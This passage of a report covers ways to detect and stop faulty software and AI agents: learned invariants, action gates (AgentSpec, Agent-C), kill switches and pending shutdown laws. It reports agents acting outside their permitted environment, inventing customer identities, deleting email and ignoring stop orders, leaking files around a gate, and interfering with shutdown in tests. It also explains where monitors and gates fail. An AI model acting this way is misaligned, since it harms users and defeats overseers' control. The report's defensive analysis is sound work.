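
Human review is the best remedy when the list is short. Anyone who knows what the purchasing program is for would object to "price paid = highest quote". Ernst and colleagues also noticed their loosened rule because it contradicted what they expected. At 30 seconds a rule, a person could read 100 rules in under an hour, but 3,000 would take 25 hours, and few people would still be paying attention at the end. The operator could prioritize rules that involve money, permissions or the quantity the system is meant to improve.

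**Learning from several versions** also helps, provided that a tool like Daikon learns a separate list of rules from each version and the lists are then compared. If the versions' records are mixed, a single faulty version contradicts the correct rule, and Daikon drops that rule. Ernst and colleagues compared lists to check their work after adding a feature to the text-replacement program. Most rules had stayed the same. One position marker had increased by exactly 1 in the old procedure and increased by at least 2 in the new one, as they intended. The same comparison would show "lowest quote" changing to "highest quote" after an edit that was supposed to change nothing. It would miss a fault that every version contains.

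### Correct behaviour that is new

A learned rule describes what a program has done so far, so a legitimate change can break it. DIDUCE also warns whenever a piece of code runs for the first time, so during Knight's failure on 1 August 2012 such a monitor would have issued warnings on all eight servers. Seven were running the new code, as planned, and the eighth was running the retired Power Peg routine. Staff who had just released new software would have expected warnings and might well have dismissed them all. The routine's name was the useful detail, because nobody had planned to run Power Peg anywhere.

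The usual response is to relearn the rules after each approved change. The operator runs the new version in a test environment, learns a new set of rules, and has someone approve the differences before deploying the version and its rules together. At Knight, the approved rules would have included the new routine but not Power Peg, so only the faulty server would still have triggered warnings.

A monitor must get approval before it relaxes a learned rule. DIDUCE relaxes a rule as soon as something breaks it, so a persistent fault triggers one warning and is then treated as normal. This happened in the memory simulator, where a bug made the simulated clock run backwards. DIDUCE warned about it early in the run, but nobody noticed the warning among many harmless ones. The researchers later found the bug by other means.

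Perkins and colleagues also suggest holding new observations back for a while and using them only if no harm has appeared. This would work for faults that become apparent within days, but AXA Rosenberg's error took 26 months to surface.

An AI agent's operator may change its model or instructions every few weeks, and a new model may reach the same result through a different sequence of tool calls. Until somebody approves a learned rule, it is therefore safer to use it to monitor the agent's actions than to block them. Dip and colleagues' system already treats learned patterns this way.

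### The flipped reward sign

TrainCheck as published would almost certainly have missed the error that made OpenAI's model write obscene text. The faulty program still cleared its gradients, updated its weights and made its calls in the right order. The sign of the reward was wrong, but TrainCheck records numbers in arrays only as hashes and does not record ordinary Python numbers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that hashes rule out detailed numerical checks. DIDUCE would not have helped either, because it ignores numbers with decimal fractions, and rewards usually have them.

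A learner like Daikon could have caught it, given the right three variables: the reward model's raw score *r*, the drift penalty *k*, and the final reward *R* that the program used for training. These invented values show what it would have seen:

| Raw score *r* | Penalty *k* | Correct reward | Reward with the flipped sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −1.9 |

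From a few correct rows, the learner would find that *R* = *r* − *k*, which is one of the linear formulas on Daikon's list. The first row of the faulty run breaks that rule. Used as a gate, the check could have stopped the program before it changed any weights, instead of letting it run all night.

The raw score reveals the fault if it is recorded as it leaves the reward model, before any other code can change its sign. The final reward alone is not enough, because both the correct and the faulty columns contain positive and negative numbers. If the sign had flipped inside the reward model's own code, the recorded score would also have been wrong and the rule would still have held. Catching that error would require the test with one cheerful and one obscene sentence.

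OpenAI would also have needed a recording from a run with the correct sign. From the faulty run, the learner would have derived *R* = −*r* − *k* as the normal behavior, so the check would have first raised an alarm when the researchers fixed the bug.

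## Gates on the actions of language-model agents

Learned rules are mostly suited to monitors, whereas a gate needs rules that someone has decided to enforce. Since 2025, several research groups have built such gates for AI agents and measured what the gates prevent and what drawbacks they have.

The gate sits in the harness, between the model's proposed call and its execution. It compares the call with the rules and, where necessary, with earlier calls and the current contents of a database. It can allow, refuse or replace the call, or refer it to a person. After a refusal, the model usually receives a message instead of the tool's result and can propose something else.

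### One rule, traced on a transfer

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing such rules. One of their examples is for an assistant that can use its owner's bank account:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. The check is a condition, in which "!" means "not". If the condition is true, the gate applies the enforcement, which here is to ask the user.

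Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send $100 to her son Bob. The assistant proposes a transfer, which triggers the rule. The gate finds Bob's account on a list of family accounts, so the condition is false and the transfer goes ahead. A month later she makes the same request, but the assistant picks the account of a colleague also called Bob. The condition is now true, so the gate pauses the transfer and shows it to the owner, who declines. The rule works only if the function behind `is_to_family_member` compares account numbers, because comparing first names would allow both transfers.

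An AgentSpec rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or tell the model which rule it has broken and let it plan again.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on a programming agent with 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two of the 25 categories, the agent ignored the risky part of the instruction and wrote harmless code. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs, which fits the reported figure of over 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. The rules had an advantage in this test because the researchers had written them from descriptions of the same risks.

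In a second test, an agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. With rules, it completed no dangerous tasks in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which allowed the robot to pour liquid only onto things on an approved list, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks.

Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a whole run took 10 to 25 seconds. If the gate requires a person's answer, the delay is as long as the person takes to respond.

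Safety rules for agents are harder to write than to run. When researchers had a language model write a rule against unsafe pouring, the rule banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such safeguards and cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Machine-written rules therefore need testing on actions they should allow as well as actions they should refuse.

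### Rules about the order of actions

Some actions break a rule only if they come too early. For example, an agent breaches privacy if it looks up a customer's order before the customer has proved who they are. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Agent-C to enforce such rules, as described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, and tested it on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline.

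In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return a camera. An agent supervised by a second language model opened the order and disclosed its details without checking the customer's identity. Agent-C's rule allows the lookup only if an earlier identity check succeeded, the order exists, and it belongs to the person identified.

Agent-C keeps a record of every call and its result. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether the session could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If not, Agent-C discards the call and makes the model generate another.

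| Model | Kept to the rules, without and with Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, 100% | 71.8%, 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7%, 100% | 66.1%, 70.6% |

Agent-C refuses any call that breaks a rule it enforces, so the 100% figures are less informative than the completion figures. Runs that broke a rule did not count as completed, so Agent-C must have turned more rule-breaking runs into compliant successes than successful runs into failures.

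### Fixed rules that raised the success rate

A gate can improve results most where the tools are permissive. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the booking system carries out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78% of a small model's failures on these tasks were silent, meaning that the database was wrong at the end but no tool had reported an error.

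The researchers added four gates, none of which calls a language model. The gates block cancellations that the fare rules forbid, incorrect baggage changes, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to a record that the agent has not read. Over 50 tasks with five runs each, the model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks in which all five runs succeeded rose from 8% to 26%. In fifteen new runs of each task, the success rate rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The success rate of GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

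The gates raised the success rate because the forbidden changes they blocked would have left the database in the wrong state. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them. The gate checked the booking record, an independent source, rather than the customer's story.

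Reddy and colleagues also compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, but the baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42. The rise in overall success had hidden the baggage gate's errors, so an operator needs to audit each gate separately.

Their gates also let a call through if the gate crashes, much as Citigroup's order system carried on when it could not calculate the value of a basket. Letting the call through avoids some false trips, but refusing would be safer for a payment or a deletion.

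A gate adds little where the tools already enforce company policy. On eight such shop tasks, the number of successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37 with a gate, largely because a badly written gate refused corrected requests that the shop's software would have accepted.

### When the facts change before the action

An agent may take a minute to plan, and the facts can change in that time. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three gates for this problem. In one of their scenarios, an agent reads that a copy of some data has passed validation and proposes to put it into use. Meanwhile, somebody else makes a change:

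| Change during planning | Gate A: refuse if anything has changed | Gate B: refuse if this record has changed | Gate C: refuse if the conditions for use no longer hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data fails validation | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| An auditor adds a note to the record | False trip | False trip | Allows |
| A note appears in an unrelated log | False trip | Allows | Allows |

The researchers ran 16 kinds of operation on a real database. Without a gate, 45.5% of actions did harm. All three gates stopped every harmful change that their rules covered. After a harmless change, Gate A refused all the actions that followed, Gate B refused 80% of them and Gate C refused none. As a result, the agent safely completed 29.0% of its actions under Gate A, 38.1% under Gate B and 74.4% under Gate C.

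Gate C appears to be the best gate only for hazards that its author foresaw. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the written conditions did not mention, such as an approval that expired while the agent was planning. Gate C let all five harmful actions through, while the two cruder gates stopped three. A sensible operator might use precise conditions for routine actions and a cruder gate for rare, irreversible ones such as deleting an archive, where a false trip wastes only a few minutes.

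Gate B recognises a changed record by its version number, so the harness has to remember which version the agent read. When the gate relied instead on the number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to harmful changes, because models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. The database also has to check and act in a single step. When the researchers forced a change between the check and the action, a separate check was no better than none. Such timing was rare in their more natural tests, where a separate check let through at most 0.2%.

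### What the agent does after a refusal

A refusal becomes part of the model's input, so it affects the next proposal. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,839 refusals after which retrying would have been unsafe. When the message reported only that the version had changed, and the agent had an out-of-date copy of the record, the agent retried 48.2% of the time. With the current record, the retry rate fell to 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the message also reported that a condition had failed, and to 1.6% when the message named the condition.

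This makes tests without a gate misleading. Suppose two agents each try to email a confidential file to a customer. The company then adds a gate that refuses attachments. One agent apologises to the customer and stops, but the other pastes the file's contents into the message. Their logs were identical before the company added the gate, so no analysis of those logs could have predicted which agent would be safe behind it. Ray proves that, in general, records of ungated runs do not determine how well the gated system will perform, even when combined with the accuracy of the gate's judgements.

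Ray also ran an agent 949 times with a gate and 949 times without, in tasks where the material it read could contain hostile instructions. A small language model acted as the gate and refused 78% of calls. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Chance may account for some of those five, but testing only the ungated agent would have missed them all.

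### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) coined the term "verifier tax" in *The Verifier Tax* for the extra conversation and computing that a gate causes. They ran two small models on τ-bench, 2,970 times in all. In the gated runs, the same model planned, proposed and checked each action. These runs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as the ungated runs.

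Dantas and colleagues use the term for a more alarming result from the same experiment. The gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They attribute this low completion rate to agents finding other unsafe routes. They rate the certainty of the finding as very low because it comes from a single study.

The gate does not explain the low figure, because agents without it completed slightly fewer tasks safely, between 0% and 2.6%. The gate hardly changed overall success, which includes unsafe success. The models' main weakness was inventing customers' identities. When one customer hesitated to give personal details, the agent entered "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, which the simulated shop accepted. Sah and colleagues suggest a fixed rule that would refuse any identifier that had not come from an earlier tool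 result.

Taken together, the experiments show costs in some places and gains in others:

| Gate | Agent | Completed without the gate | Completed with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec rules | Household robot, safe tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Four fixed airline rules | gpt-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Model checking its own actions | GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% |
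| Small model as a strict judge | Ray's test agent | 25.4% | 18.0% |

The studies count completed tasks differently, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Task completion fell most in the last row, where the gate blocked most of the agent's proposed actions. Fixed rules slightly lowered completion on the robot tasks and raised it on the customer-service tasks.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

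A gate fully enforces a rule if it never lets a violation through and never interferes with an agent that would have complied. Ray proves that a gate can fully enforce exactly those rules whose every violation shows at a definite point in the record of actions, provided that the gate's memory can keep track of the record. Computer scientists call these rules *safety properties*. The result builds on a paper that Schneider published in 2000 about programs that monitor other programs.

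A cap on transfers is a safety property because no later action can undo a breach. Suppose an agent may send one recipient at most £1,000 a day and proposes transfers of £400, £500 and £200 to the same recipient on one day. The first two total £900 and comply regardless of what follows, so the gate allows them. The third would bring the total to £1,100, so the gate refuses it.

A gate cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", because it has to decide on each payment before any confirmation exists. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come and the gate cannot take the money back, but if it refuses, it may obstruct an agent that would have confirmed the payment. The record never shows a violation at a definite point, because a confirmation could always still follow. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule.

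In practice, a gate can enforce a stricter rule with a definite point of violation, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". This delays some legitimate payments but never leaves more than one unconfirmed. Agent-C accepts rules of the form "after opening a file, close it" by assuming that every session ends. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C marks the session as ended in error, which reports the violation but does not close the file.

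A gate also checks an action only before it starts. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested several safeguards on simulated robots in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. Those that checked commands in advance stopped unauthorised ones about equally well, but detected none of the faults that developed during an action. Continuous monitoring detected 61% of these faults.

### Rules that depend on meaning

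"Never email private data to an unapproved recipient" is also a safety property, because a violation occurs at the moment of sending. But enforcing it requires deciding whether the message contains private data, and a phone number, for example, might belong to a customer or to the company's help desk. A gate usually leaves that judgement to a language model or another fallible classifier.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 emails to unapproved recipients, of which 20 contain private data. A judge gives each email a score from 0 to 1, and the gate holds those above a threshold. With invented but plausible numbers:

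| Threshold | Private emails missed | Harmless emails held |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 980 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 20 | 80 of 980 |
| 0.2 | 0 of 20 | 400 of 980 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches three more private emails and holds 320 more harmless ones. For any given information there is a best possible trade-off between catching private emails and holding harmless ones, and Ray points out that no combination of judges using the same information can beat it. A judge with more information might. For example, one that could look up the company's own phone numbers would stop confusing them with customers' numbers.

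Ray measured the trade-off with 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful. For one judge, a threshold meant to miss at most 10% of the harmful instructions missed 1% and blocked 78% of the harmless ones. When the target was 5%, the procedure set thresholds that made every judge block everything. The small sample explains this better than the judges' quality does, because each threshold was set using only about half of the 35 harmful instructions. That is too few for this kind of procedure to guarantee a 5% miss rate, however good the judge was.

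Misses also add up when an agent keeps trying. If a judge misses 5% of violations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 14 violations gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

### A wrong goal behind a working gate

A gate cannot check the rule "the agent pursues the right goal" against the record of actions. Armstrong and Mindermann show algebraically that the same behaviour can fit a goal and its exact opposite, so there is no definite point at which an operator can tell from the record that the goal is wrong. The operator could instead have a model judge whether each action serves the company's purpose, but that is a rule about meaning and brings the same misses and false trips.

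A gate can still limit the harm. Suppose a shop's agent should pay valid refund claims and reject invalid ones, but its objective is inverted. Each day it receives 300 invalid claims of £40 each and pays them all, which costs the shop £12,000. A gate that caps refunds at £2,000 a day cuts the loss by five-sixths. But when refunds reach the cap, the shop does not know whether the agent is faulty or a bad batch of products has led to many valid claims.

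The inverted agent also turns away customers with valid claims. The cap cannot prevent this, because an agent that never pays makes no call for the gate to refuse. "Every valid claim is eventually paid" has the same form as "every payment is eventually confirmed", so a gate cannot enforce it.

The shop could let a gate check these cases too by requiring the agent to call a "reject claim" tool before it turns anyone away. If the refund policy depends only on facts in the order database, such as the date of purchase, the gate could then check every rejection as well as every payment, and it would block the inverted agent's first wrong decision. If the policy depends on whether a customer's explanation is reasonable, the shop must again rely on a fallible judge.

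Even a fallible judge would refuse most of an inverted agent's proposals, and those refusals are evidence that the agent is corrupted. A judge that misses 5% of violations has an 86% chance of refusing the first three in a row, so an operator that stopped the agent at the third refusal would usually do so before paying any invalid claims.

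## Stop mechanisms for running AI agents

Repeated refusals at a gate are good evidence that an agent is faulty, but they don't stop it. Even an instant, complete kill switch helps only once the fault has been detected. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026 and published the rules it wrote in response.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test acted outside their permitted environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team had noticed early signs in late May, and that some of these should have led to an earlier response. As with Knight's 97 emails, the signs reached people, but no one stopped the system in response.

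OpenAI's automatic monitors didn't help either, because they were not running on the model involved. The company had underestimated that model's capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Retrospective tests mentioned in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had suitable detectors but had not applied them to its own tests.

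OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new procedure for detecting and pausing dangerous model activity. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards in the model's tool calls, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting such activity. If a critical security boundary has probably failed, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

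OpenAI's rule determines what happens to alerts that nobody can explain in time. Suppose ten of the most severe alerts arrive in a month. Staff quickly show that six are false and one is real, but three are still unclear after half an hour. If staff had to prove a fault before pausing anything, they would pause one activity. Under OpenAI's rule, they pause four, including the three with unclear alerts. Some of the extra pauses will be false alarms, but a training run can usually resume from a saved copy. Citigroup's covering desk had the opposite default, and trading continued because nobody escalated the alerts.

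Two half-hour periods are still too long when a fault causes losses quickly. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, so staff who used both periods in full would have paused its router too late to prevent the loss. AXA Rosenberg's clients, by contrast, lost only about $10,000 an hour on average.

The pause also depends on somebody responding to the alert, so it would not have helped during the flipped-reward run in 2019, when the researchers were asleep. OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. For customers who use Astra, a model that OpenAI rates as critically capable of cyberattacks, monitors already stop potentially unauthorised activity without waiting for OpenAI's staff. In ChatGPT or the programming agent Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue. When another company's software calls the model directly, there may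 be nobody to ask, so the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks that have little to do with security.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads, so operators have a reason to monitor only what looks dangerous. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on its "highest risk workloads", as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, and it misjudged which ones those were. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools, and for all use of Astra with tools.

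Even full coverage would miss many inverted objectives, because these monitors look mainly for security breaches. The purchasing program that pays £118 instead of £100 uses only its permitted access, so the monitors would probably never page anyone about it. The operator would need a separate price check connected to the same switch.

OpenAI also reports clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve its restart, but does not name them. There is a good case for giving these powers to different people. Many people should be able to stop a run, because a mistaken stop usually does little harm. Fewer should be able to restart one, preferably not the people whose deadline depends on it. At Goldman, one employee could lift the circuit breakers on their own.

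OpenAI restarted its work in stages, as stock exchanges do. It paused some training for two weeks, which Forlini describes as the first time it paused development over safety, and then continued with smaller runs under stricter controls. On 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, it resumed the large run it had held back.

### What a stop involves

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, gave an agent access to her email and told it to ask before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. She typed orders to stop from her phone, but the agent continued until she ran to the computer it was using and ended the program. Yue attributed this to the agent losing her original instruction when it condensed a long conversation to save space. If so, the agent's objective had been corrupted, because it was still tidying the inbox but no longer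 had the requirement to ask first.

An order to stop reaches the model as text, just as the original instruction did, and the model can fail to follow either. A kill switch therefore has to act on the software around the model. Some models have also interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests, so the switch must be placed where the agent cannot alter it.

Ending the program is only one part of a stop. For an agent that can spend money and send messages, a sensible order would be:

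| Step | What may happen if the operator skips it |
|---|---|
| Refuse all new tool calls at the gate | The agent keeps acting while staff look for the right program to end |
| Copy the logs and the agent's working memory | Staff cannot find out what went wrong |
| End the agent's process and any others it started | Helper agents carry on with their parts of the task |
| Revoke its passwords and access keys | A copy that staff have missed can still pay or send |
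| Cancel queued actions | Delayed emails and scheduled payments go out after the agent has stopped |
| List the half-finished tasks and settle each one | Suppliers wait for payment, or the next agent pays them twice |

Staff should close the gate first because this takes effect immediately and leaves everything else intact. They can then take a minute to copy the agent's memory, some of which may disappear when its process ends. They should also disable any software that automatically restarts the agent after a crash, since it could also restart the agent after a deliberate stop.

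Revoking an agent's password may not stop it, because many services give a program a temporary key after it logs in, and that key may remain valid for, say, an hour after the password changes. The service has to cancel the key as well. Staff also need their own accounts with permission to cancel the agent's pending actions. If only the agent's account can cancel its scheduled payments, for example, revoking its access first will leave those payments in the queue.

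Tasks that a stop leaves half-finished usually need the most thought. Suppose an agent orders a part in two steps, first paying the supplier and then marking the order as placed. If the stop comes between the two, the supplier has the money but the company's records show the order as not yet placed. A repaired agent that starts from those records will pay again. The company can prevent this by giving each order a unique reference and having the payment service refuse a second payment with the same one. Without such references, someone must compare the company's records with the bank's before the restart. European trading rules require firms to plan for what remains to be dealt with after they use a kill switch.

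The bank's records also help confirm that the agent has stopped. A control panel may show the agent as "off" because one process has ended, even though a copy is still running elsewhere. Ten minutes without a new payment at the bank is better evidence, provided the agent normally makes payments more often than that.

### Automatic containment and repair

Software can do some of the cleanup after an agent has done something harmful. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that does this with rules, each of which names a tool, describes an incident in ordinary language and gives a remedy. One example rule applies whenever the agent runs code. If the code has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, the agent must delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed. AIR then ends the original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

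Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents, all using GPT-5, by giving them risky tasks. Adding up their results across the different kinds of risk gives:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming agent | 567 | 542 | All 122 that the researchers considered repairable |
| Household robot (simulated) | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Web-browsing agent | 47 | 44 | 43 |

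The success rates are high, but for the programming agent they exclude 445 incidents, almost four-fifths of the total, that the researchers counted as irreversible. Some of these involved posting sensitive files online, and others involved deleting them. AIR could detect such an incident and write a rule against repeating it, but only a gate could have prevented it from happening the first time.

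AIR's detection and repair together took an average of 17 seconds for the programming agent, 31 for the robot and 38 for the browser, which is much faster than paging a person. The checks slowed safe tasks by 40% to 44%. AIR caused no false trips in 50 safe robot tasks or 35 safe browser tasks. With only 50 tasks, the robot's true false-trip rate could be as high as about 6%. The browser test is weaker evidence because the agent failed 27 of the 35 tasks for other reasons.

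The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection fell to 85% for the programming agent, 89% for the browser and 96% for the robot. Some of GPT-5's remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

AIR is poorly suited to agents with inverted objectives because the agent decides whether an incident has occurred and carries out the repair. In these tests, the danger came from the task, so the agent's judgement was still reasonably sound. An agent with a faulty objective may see nothing wrong, or may repair the damage in a way that serves that objective. AIR also lets the agent keep its tools until it has finished the repair. When the agent's objective is in doubt, it would be safer to stop the agent first and leave the repair to a person, a fixed script or a different model with its own credentials.

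### Who can pull the plug

Parties other than the company running an agent can also stop it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels of intervention, from chips and buildings up to software and communications. At each level, the switch's owner, who may not be the AI system's developer, has technical control of it and can take narrow or broad action. The last two rows below use CSET's examples, and the first two apply the same idea to an ordinary business agent.

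| Owner of the switch | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|
| Company running the agent | Disable one tool | Stop all its agents |
| Model's provider | Cut off one customer | Withdraw the model |
| Network operator | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses |
| Data-centre owner | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre |

How broad the intervention should be depends on the incident. Blocking an address or withdrawing access to the model may be enough to stop a criminal from misusing a commercial service. An agent that has left its permitted environment without its operator noticing may require several broader actions at once, which the owners have to coordinate.

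Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions that someone must answer before ordering a stop: where the incident comes from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. An operator can settle in advance who controls each action and how to reach them, but finding the source of an incident depends on detection and good logs.

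### Proposals and laws

Several governments want to make shutdown mechanisms compulsory. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order that called for an expert panel to develop new AI safety measures (Chen, 2026, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*). The recommendations of 18 November would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

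The state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, and developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut them down (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Requiring a demonstration is better than accepting a written promise, because Knight's traders wrongly assumed that their firm could stop trading with one command. Legislators can propose bills to carry out the recommendations when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on "real shutdown authority".

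According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), California would also cut the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. Even 24 hours is much longer than OpenAI's half-hour. A state order could help when a company refuses to stop a dangerous system, but it would rarely come in time for a fault that does its damage in minutes.

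US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026) explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* as a risky action by the model that its developer did not intend. Actions resulting from an inverted objective could meet that definition if they were dangerous enough, but officials would first need to know what the developer had intended.

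CSET's explainer links to a Senate bill and another House bill on the same subject. None of the Californian or federal proposals had become law by 23 November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Lieu, now chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants his bill passed before the newly elected Congress takes office (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

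Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Overseers must also be able to monitor the systems to detect anomalies. Article 14 would not normally cover an agent that only buys office supplies. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

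### Objections to shutdown powers

A broad stop can harm people who have nothing to do with the fault. If a provider withdraws a model, every customer loses it, including any hospital that relies on it. Defenders of the proposals answer that a shutdown need not be total. California's panel has in mind several layers of intervention rather than a single on-off switch, and Lieu's bill includes throttling.

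An operator can also justify using a narrow switch on much weaker evidence. Suppose an agent might be about to cause £50 million of damage. Withdrawing the whole model for an hour would cost its customers £1 million, while blocking one account would cost £1,000. By the formula used for Citigroup's warnings, withdrawing the model is worthwhile if about one alert in 50 is right, and blocking the account if one in 50,000 is. This assumes that blocking the account would stop the damage. At Knight, disconnecting the one faulty server would have ended the losses at first, but not after the fault had spread to the other seven.

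If the state can order an emergency shutdown, the order takes effect before the company can challenge it in court, and the harm from an hour's unjustified shutdown may be impossible to undo. Officials could also use the power as a threat in an unrelated dispute. The attorney Parag Amin compared kill switches to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep for emergencies. The comparison supports requiring companies to have a switch, but it is less helpful for deciding whether officials should be able to use it, since a fire extinguisher is normally used by the business that owns it.

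A better reply is to limit the power to cases where a company has refused to act, as California's panel suggests. A law could also make each order expire after a day or two unless a judge confirmed it, but the judge would need a standard to apply. Bureau of AI points out that the proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A breach of a named security boundary would be easier to review than "dangerous behaviour", although a list of such breaches would miss unforeseen ones.

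Finally, an agent may be running in too many places for one switch to stop it. A company can end the process on its own server while helper agents continue in another company's data centre. If someone has downloaded an open model and runs it on their own computers, its developer cannot shut it down, and RAND notes that such models are also harder to monitor. Revoking credentials partly helps, because an agent on an unknown machine still needs an account to move money or send email. A bank can freeze that account without finding the machine, but only after it notices something wrong with the payments.

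## A purchasing agent with a flipped objective, check by check

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to buy machine parts. The agent makes 40 purchases an hour, eight hours a day, at about £2,000 each. For each part, it narrows the offers to two valid quotes, scores both for overall value (price, delivery date and quality) and orders the one with the higher score. Then a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the scores. From the next morning, the agent orders the worse quote every time and overpays by an average of £300. Over 320 purchases, this costs the company £96,000 a day, or £200 per working minute.

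| Check | After the flip | When it trips | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchase above £5,000 | About £2,300 each | Never | Unlimited |
| No more than £800,000 a day | £736,000 | Never | Unlimited |
| Order, delivery and invoice match | They match | Never | Unlimited |
| No more than £700,000 a day | £736,000 | After 7.6 hours | £91,000 |
| Average price paid | Up 15% | After about 5 hours | £61,000 |
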